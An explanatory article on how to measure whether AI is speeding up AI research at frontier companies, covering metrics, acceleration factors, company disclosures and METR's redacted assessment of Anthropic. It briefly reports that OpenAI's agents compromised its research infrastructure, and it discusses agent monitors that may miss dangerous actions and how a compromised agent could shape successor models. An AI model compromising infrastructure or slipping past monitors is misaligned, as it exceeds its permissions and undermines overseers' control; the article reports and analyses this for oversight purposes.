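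To choose between the explanations, the official needs the total number of chips used for research. If it grew from 100,000 to 300,000, internal inference used 40 per cent of them at both the start and the end, and the delivery is a sufficient explanation. If it grew only to 180,000, internal inference took every additional chip, and its share rose from 40 to 67 per cent. Assuming that chips cost the same throughout and other costs are small, the capital share could then have reached 89 per cent only if the payroll had shrunk by about a tenth, which looks much more like automation.

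Evidence that a company is running many AI agents wouldn't prove that its research had sped up, because the agents might achieve very little. A government official could ask the company to measure efficiency using training runs of a fixed size, which would remove the advantage of scale. A change in any one metric could have an innocent explanation, and it usually takes another metric to rule that out, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using them in combination.

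### How early each figure would change

Test scores are leading indicators, because an AI system has to be able to do a task before a company can safely hand it over. They show that automation is getting closer but not how far off it is. Concurrent indicators, such as the distribution of chips, researchers' hours or AI's role in decisions, measure how much a company is currently using AI. Lagging indicators, such as efficiency gains or rising benchmark scores, measure the pace of progress and change only after faster research has produced better models.

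Chan, Padarath and colleagues call many of their own metrics lagging, including those on AI use, because they record automation that has already happened. Once such figures look alarming, there may be much less time to intervene.

The figures on use are probably the best compromise for a timely warning, because they are less speculative than test scores and arrive earlier than measurements of pace. Unfortunately, they include the two metrics that the paper rates as most sensitive: the distribution of computing power and AI's role in major decisions.

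### What companies, governments and outsiders should collect

The paper recommends that companies start measuring the extent of automation with headcount, computing power and capital share, which they can largely take from existing records. It also recommends using test scores and staff surveys to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. For oversight, it recommends starting with AI's role in major decisions, researchers' time and the permission lists.

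Governments would develop systems for confidential reporting, with the data possibly combined across the industry. The paper suggests that these reports could cover AI's role in decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and the capital share. Non-profit researchers and other third parties can estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. They can also write the time-tracking software and design the surveys.

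Companies would have to use the same definitions. If one classed an AI agent that checks experiments as internal inference and another classed it as evaluation, the first would appear more automated. Such errors matter particularly for detecting a local explosion, because that depends on whether one company differs from the rest.

Most of the figures would come from the companies, and outsiders would find them hard to verify. A company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, or overstate it to impress investors or recruits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that independent bodies check the results, as they already do for benchmarks, or that companies hire them to run the surveys.

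### How to calculate an acceleration factor

An acceleration factor compares the present pace of progress with an earlier one:

acceleration factor = points gained per year now ÷ points gained per year in the baseline period

Suppose a company's best model scored 120 on an index at the start of the baseline period and 138 eighteen months later, a gain of 12 points a year. If the score then rose to 162 over the next twelve months, the pace would be 24 points a year, twice the baseline pace, so the factor would be 2. In practice, analysts fit a trend to many models because any single one may be unusually good or bad.

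In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to check whether progress had sped up. Progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

The choice of baseline can change the measured speedup as much as anything the company does. A pace of 24 points a year is 3 times a baseline of 8, 2 times a baseline of 12 and 1.5 times a baseline of 16. Infobae reported that METR acknowledged growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, the recent pace would look more exceptional than it is.

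The factor also depends on which models the analyst includes. Anthropic had earlier published a factor of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the public models alone could be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased ones ruled this out. This matters because a single jump can look like an acceleration. If an index normally gains 12 points a year and one invention adds another 6, the factor is 1.5 that year and returns to 1 the next.

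Inconsistent dates can cause a similar error. If an analyst dated older models by their public release and the newest ones by the end of training, recent gains would seem to have taken less time than they did.

The factor will be wrong unless a point near the top of the index stands for as much progress as a point near the bottom. Adding the same number to every score, or doubling them all, leaves the factor unchanged. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole.

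Researchers can test for acceleration without choosing a date at which it began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, to past scores on four measures of AI capability, then tested how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress even if people invented it with little help from AI.

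An acceleration factor doesn't show what caused the acceleration, so people can accept the number and still disagree about what it means. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, reported in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that after METR published its estimate, some sceptics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

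The calculation is also slow. Even with a year of data and access to unreleased models, METR could only narrow the factor to between 1.5 and 2.8. Larger steps between models would make the change easier to see as it continued. But in Chan and colleagues' example, the pace goes from doubled to tenfold in seven months, and an official who waited for a precise estimate could lose much of that time.

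### What would count as the beginning?

Chan and colleagues leave a precise test of this to future work. They also don't know how a single measure of software quality should weigh a cheaper AI system against a more capable one. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain similarly asked, in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), how anyone would know what counts as "better". He suggested that each new AI might be asked to refine the definition. If so, an index fixed in advance could miss some of what the AI systems were improving.

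Many writers call the same process recursive self-improvement, a term that has no agreed meaning either. Tom Cunningham's collection, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), includes Yudkowsky's 2007 description of an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and Vernor Vinge's 1993 "singularity", a point where "our old models must be discarded". Yudkowsky describes how a system works and Vinge describes its effect on the world, but neither defines a number that a company could report.

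More recent classifications try to separate ordinary uses of AI from more worrying ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a range of activities, from an AI system revising its own answers to one conducting AI research. In between, a system may adapt the software it works through or train on data it has generated.

The research organisation RAND has published its own taxonomy of activities relevant to self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI writes most of the new code at several frontier companies, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It found no systematic reporting of the share of research that is automated, the computing power given to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models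 comes from AI's ideas. Measuring computing power would partly fill the second gap, but none of the fourteen metrics directly counts improvements that came from AI's ideas. That number would help to distinguish an AI-driven acceleration from one that people produced with more chips.

Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on security problems with governments and industry, distinguishes routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Jackson asks which configurations of AI systems call for stronger safeguards. This differs from asking whether progress has sped up, since a risky configuration might need safeguards before it had produced any gains. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need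 a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

People can also agree on the facts but classify them differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see today's use of AI in research as the early stage of a feedback loop, and others who see the same tools as fairly mundane. Ball calls using AI to improve AI a long-standing practice. He distinguishes it from letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, which he wants the law to prevent.

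A definition based on full autonomy would be the easiest to state. Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. However, progress could speed up a great deal before that point, and METR thought Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked this possibility. METR later said that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled while its researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant.

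The companies' safety policies contain more practical thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "High" for self-improvement if its effect would equal giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This threshold describes the model's ability, so a model could meet it before research had sped up much. Anthropic's threshold requires AI to compress two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one, so the company would know that it had crossed the threshold only after the acceleration had happened.

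These definitions can give very different start dates for the same explosion. In Chan and colleagues' example, it begins on day one if the test is full autonomy, and in the tenth month if the test is a doubling of the pace. Defining it as years of progress compressed into months suggests something closer to a tenfold acceleration, which arrives around month 17.

In a filing for its stock-market flotation in autumn 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. METR's report came out a few days later, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and the policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. This is hard to determine partly because METR measured the pace against March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to 2018 to 2024. Converting one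 speed-up factor into the other requires estimating how much faster or slower progress was in the later period.

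## What have the companies disclosed about AI doing their research?

Whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research depends partly on how much of that research AI now does. Anthropic and OpenAI both volunteered figures on this in 2026. Each chose its own units, and even one company's figures can vary widely depending on what it counts.

### How much of Anthropic's code does Claude write?

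Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code.

The 80 per cent refers to lines of production code. Anthropic considers it conservative because its software misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and because the remainder includes lines that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes a third figure, from TIME, of 70 to 90 per cent of the code used in developing future models.

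Engineers who now write only a fifth of the code are not necessarily getting five times as much done. According to a guess in a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code that has little value.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic, too, says its count almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the company would not have assigned anyone to it. Engineers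 also have more code to review, which has become a bottleneck.

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 comes from a poll of 130 people on its research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, so the figure does not measure how much faster they were working than a year earlier, when they already had AI tools. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

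Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones are worth doing. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so it doesn't mean that real training runs have become 52 times as fast.

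To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of comparisons. How often Claude would improve on a researcher's decisions in ordinary work therefore depends on how often researchers take detours.

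Claude has also run a whole research project, which tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could achieve. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

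### What does it mean for Claude to "lead"?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to cover all of its AI research and development, including the parts that aren't code. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where the work is fully automated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels.

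Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At AL3, where AI "collaborates", an engineer closely directs Claude while it does large parts of the repair. At AL4, where AI "leads", the engineer asks Claude to stop the crashes and supervises while it does most of the work. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the solution with no human involved.

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. These figures are compatible with Claude having written over 80 per cent of the code in May, because work that an engineer directs closely is still at AL3 even if Claude writes every line.

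To calculate the index, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says the company sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 groups, with 378 in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

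Claude was therefore judging its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. If the judge were consistently too generous, every month's figure would be too high, but the index could still show a rise. However, if Anthropic replaced the judge with a newer model, the index might change even if the work had not.

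The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent may also overstate the change in daily work, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. In August at least 64 per cent of the work was at AL3. If much of that is just short of AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could double the index within a month or two. The index could also level off while Claude continued to improve, if the remaining tasks are much harder to hand over.

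Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions that month. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and selects about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these a week are passed to a person.

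The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses much of what they do. To tell which, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor catches. Missed actions are a considerable risk because research agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the company's next AI systems.

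The third set of figures covers computing power. In one week of July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. For R&D that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative and says that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. One week of data cannot show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

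### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

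The definition of the intern doesn't include a success rate, so it's hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal. It also leaves people to define the tasks. In OpenAI's data, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks of several days would presumably need more still.

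By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours for each day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. This is a large change in how people work, but the figure includes time agents spent on failed approaches as well as successful ones.

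OpenAI also reported that its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025. OpenAI says its computing power has also grown a lot since then, so it is hard to know how many of the extra experiments were due to AI. There is some evidence that agents are removing small delays. Researchers have been posting fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help. Several teams that held sessions to help colleagues with experiments have also seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements.

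High-level planning accounts for a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This suggests people still decide what to research, though the amount of text isn't a good measure of influence. An agent might need 50,000 tokens to write a program and 200 to recommend cancelling a training run, and the recommendation could matter far more. The survey of major decisions that Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed would be a better way to find out who decides what to research.

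The most unusual data in OpenAI's publication show what happened to its computing power when it restricted some of its research. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on Astra, a model it suspected had critical hacking capabilities.

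In the week after that, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. A government that asked a company to pause work on one model, and then checked only total chip use, could not tell whether the company had complied.

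OpenAI wants the law to require frontier companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and plans to keep publishing such information in the meantime. It may already have passed another milestone, since the blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that the company has rated a later model, Astra 6.2, "High" for AI self-improvement under its safety policy.

Google's leaders also say that AI is speeding up their research. The same blog quotes Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. Google DeepMind gave a more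 specific example in 2025, announcing that one of its AI models had made its own training more efficient. That is only one improvement, and an official would need to know how many there were and how much they contributed together.

### Why the figures don't allow a ranking

An official who wanted to know whether one company was pulling ahead might start by putting the published figures side by side:

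| Figure | What it counts | Compared with | Period | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: over 80%** | Lines of code by Claude | All lines merged into production | May 2026 | Software that attributes code |
| **Anthropic: 26%** | Work that Claude leads | All AI R&D work measured | August 2026 | A Claude model |
| **Anthropic: 4-fold** | Output with Mythos Preview | Estimated output with no AI | March 2026 | 130 employees |
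| **Anthropic: 76%** | Sessions that succeeded without corrections | Sessions on the most open-ended tasks | May 2026 | A Claude model |
| **OpenAI: 3.1** | Eight-hour days of agents' running time | Days of human labour in research | Mid-August 2026 | Usage records |
| **OpenAI: over half** | Successful tasks with human intervention | All successful tasks of four to eight hours | Six months to summer 2026 | An AI classifier |

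Adding these figures together would be meaningless because the same work can appear in several rows. If Claude leads the repair of a training run, its code may count towards the 80 per cent, the repair towards the 26 per cent, and the engineer's impression of Claude's help towards the fourfold gain.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report how often their agents succeed, but the figures cannot be compared directly because the companies define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the agent needed no corrections, whereas OpenAI counts a task as a success even if somebody intervened. If agents completed 80 out of 100 tasks but needed corrections on 45 of those 80, the success rate would be 80 per cent under OpenAI's definition and 35 per cent under Anthropic's.

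Converting one company's figures into the other's units doesn't help much either. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would put in 90,000 agent-workdays every day. If 3,000 people (an invented number) worked with them, that would be 30 agent-workdays for each human workday, about ten times OpenAI's ratio. Anthropic might be that far ahead in its use of agents, or it might have included agents that were waiting for an answer, or the two companies might differ in how they count the helpers that an agent starts. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as "researchers".

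Anthropic's index rose by more than 25 percentage points in six months, so comparing one company's figure for May with another's for August could make the wrong company appear to be ahead. If a company publishes a new measure each time, nobody can track its progress from one report to the next.

These voluntary publications are only a start on the systematic reporting that Sarma and colleagues found to be missing. Anthropic rates its work on Epoch AI's scale, and OpenAI uses Epoch AI's classification of research activities, which divides research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If both companies rated the same list of activities on the scale in the same month, and the same outsider checked a sample of the ratings, an official could compare the two companies' results. Anthropic has called on other companies to publish similar measurements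 regularly.

### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic's threshold requires AI to cause a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so the shares of code and research that Claude handles do not determine whether the company has crossed it. Even a doubled pace would not be enough if part of the increase had other causes. Suppose the company's models used to gain 12 points a year on a capability index and now gain 24. If 4 of the additional 12 points came from more chips and the other 8 from AI, then AI would have raised the pace from 12 points to 20, a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the required doubling.

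Anthropic once used its staff's reports of a fourfold productivity gain to argue that it was far from the threshold, estimating that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a 40-fold speed-up of researchers' work would do much more than double progress. Its author guesses that a fivefold speed-up might be enough, and understands a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require about eightfold. If fivefold is enough, a true fourfold gain would already have put Anthropic close to its threshold. The disagreement is about how much research speeds up when researchers work faster but have no more computing power, and Whitfill and Wu's two elasticity estimates imply opposite answers.

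Anthropic also tracks its pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the measure, the trend steepened with Mythos Preview, but the company attributed this to advances by human researchers. The notes also describe the index as a lagging indicator, because its slope reflects the work that went into building a model, not what the model will contribute once in use.

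Anthropic's later estimates were higher. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the system card (the document released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and about 1.7-fold in the card for a Haiku model, as Mowshowitz reported. Both figures were close enough to the twofold threshold that the choice of baseline, or of what to credit to AI, could determine whether it had been crossed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewers found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

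On 5 November Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, confirmed that AI was accelerating the company's work but said the size of the effect was difficult to determine. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

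Two documents followed within five days. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended filing for its stock-market flotation, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It had decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

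A decision based on expectations can give officials an earlier warning than one based on finished models, because the company doesn't have to wait for the acceleration to appear in its results. It is also harder to check, because an outsider would need to see the unreleased models and forecasts that led Anthropic to its conclusion. The company's staff would also have to explain how they had separated the effect of AI from that of more chips and better human ideas.

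## What can outside examiners learn inside a company?

Five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, METR published what it found when it examined the company's internal records. METR was acting as an outside examiner, meaning a person or body that is independent of a company and gets access to its non-public information to assess it. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But the published report omits most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

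### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out a week later. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration.

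Anthropic gave METR its internal test scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and figures on what AI agents had spent on them. METR also saw how efficient training had become, how much computing power went into training in each area, how many people worked on research, and which of them had contributed to particular advances. It also received data on code output, staff surveys and spending on running AI agents. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, the company shared forecasts for a future model as well. The data included parts of the breakdown of computing power, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider one of the two most sensitive of their fourteen metrics.

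METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two organisations agreed in advance on a wide range of topics, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic declined to share relevant information in a few cases, but it provided a lot of help from two employees who METR believes know more than anyone else about measuring the acceleration. They met METR's researchers often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. Without them METR could easily have misread the records, but their help also meant that Anthropic's own staff prepared part of the evidence.

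*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary from a consultancy, says that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's test scores. An examiner who works from records can catch a company misinterpreting its data, but would find it much harder to notice that a record was missing or wrong. The results were less comfortable for Anthropic than its public statements, which is some evidence that the company did not select the data to make itself look better.

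METR's researchers had not expected to find much acceleration. Research tends to get harder, and progress has depended on growth in computing power, so they thought some other input would have to grow remarkably fast for progress to accelerate much. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The examiners' change of mind makes their conclusion more credible, though readers can't see all of the evidence that persuaded them.

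### How METR reached its estimate

METR relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The models behind this estimate included three recent ones that the public had never used, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. A single visit that ended in August would have missed Model 4.

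These models raised the estimate above Anthropic's own 1.7 and made it less likely that a single lucky jump explained the rise. For example, a company that normally gains one point a month might release a model that is six points better than expected. The next three models, released two months apart, should gain six points in total if the jump was a one-off, or twelve if the pace has doubled. After the first of these models, the two cases would differ by only two points, which could easily be measurement error. After the third, they would differ by six points, which would be harder to dismiss.

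An analyst needs a substitute for the release date to put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Brinsa describes the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees as one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Outsiders don't normally learn this date, and without it they can't tell how long a company benefited from a model before selling it.

The 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. The result also depends on how much harder the most difficult test tasks are than the rest. If they are only slightly harder, a model that solves them has made a small advance, and the estimated acceleration is smaller. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9,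 and METR said that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR therefore combined the index with its other evidence. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Team members disagreed, and METR was less certain about tasks with vaguer goals, which probably include much of deciding what to research.

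METR found that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which addresses the simplest objection, that Anthropic was just training bigger models. More computing power could still have contributed, since a company can also use additional chips to run more experiments or more AI agents.

METR estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026. Infobae reports METR's warning that this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

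The interviews give some idea of how AI could have had such an effect without doing research on its own. One researcher said that researchers used to skip some experiments because coding an idea could take up to two days. With AI to write the code, they tried far more ideas. This would help most if researchers had a long list of promising ideas they had never had time to test, and the gain might fade once they had tested those ideas.

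METR gave little weight to polls in which staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. Staff had answered by clicking an emoji on Slack, and the average was about twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that a shortage of better algorithms, training compute, chips for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This bears directly on the question that Whitfill and Wu could not settle with 27 yearly observations, and METR had much better data. However, METR was not confident in the result, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed this analysis from the public version, so economists can't use it to improve their models.

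### What Anthropic removed, and why

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done this and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

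METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some removals were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The detailed account of the data METR had seen was also removed, leaving a summary.

Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded, examine the trend in the index, and see roughly what kinds of other data METR used, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted that other data sensibly. This is a serious gap because much of the evidence readers can't see had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

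Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He said Anthropic was still assessing this trade-off, and that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

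McCandlish's argument is stronger here than it would be for most evidence about safety. If a company publishes proof that its monitoring catches misbehaving agents, or that a particular change made its research much faster, other companies can copy the monitoring or the change. But Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to keep a research speedup secret. Readers can't tell which of the removed information would have sped up a dangerous race if published, and which would only have reduced Anthropic's lead.

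Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. He wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Brinsa thinks the speed-up matters less than how little of the evidence outsiders see and how late they see it.

Six weeks before the report, Cotra (2026) made the most developed case for publishing evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outside scientists should have to trust examiners' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would also let companies learn from one another's safety work, bring in scientists who have much less to gain from faster AI, and help people distinguish competent examiners from overly friendly ones.

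The first benefit Cotra names conflicts with McCandlish's concern, since a rival might learn how to speed up as well as how to be safe. Her point about judging the examiners is harder to answer, because the published report might look much the same if METR had been too credulous about Anthropic's data or too alarmed by it. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and she thought a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers of the published Anthropic assessment could not do the same. A second group of examiners could at least read the full version under the same confidentiality terms and publish whether they agreed with METR.

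### Had Anthropic already crossed its own threshold?

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests were saturating.

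The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

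Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the public wording placed Anthropic below its threshold and left out the possibility that it had already crossed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider with only the public version could not have discovered the understatement.

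METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from them were low. It had been more critical in May, when it judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

It is unclear from METR's figures whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. For AI alone to have doubled the pace with the same share, progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before, which is well inside the range METR considered possible. METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which adds to the uncertainty.

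By 10 November, Cotra and Anthropic agreed that the company had reached its threshold, though not necessarily on when it had done so. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, Anthropic's announcement came about 17 weeks late. That delay would be more than half of the seven months it takes to go from a doubled pace to a tenfold one in Chan and colleagues' example.

### Examining several companies at once

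METR's assessment compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's research might have doubled in speed over the same year. To detect a local intelligence explosion, an examiner would need comparable measurements from several companies.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR got Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a joint exercise between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would deliberately cause harm, by studying whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity.

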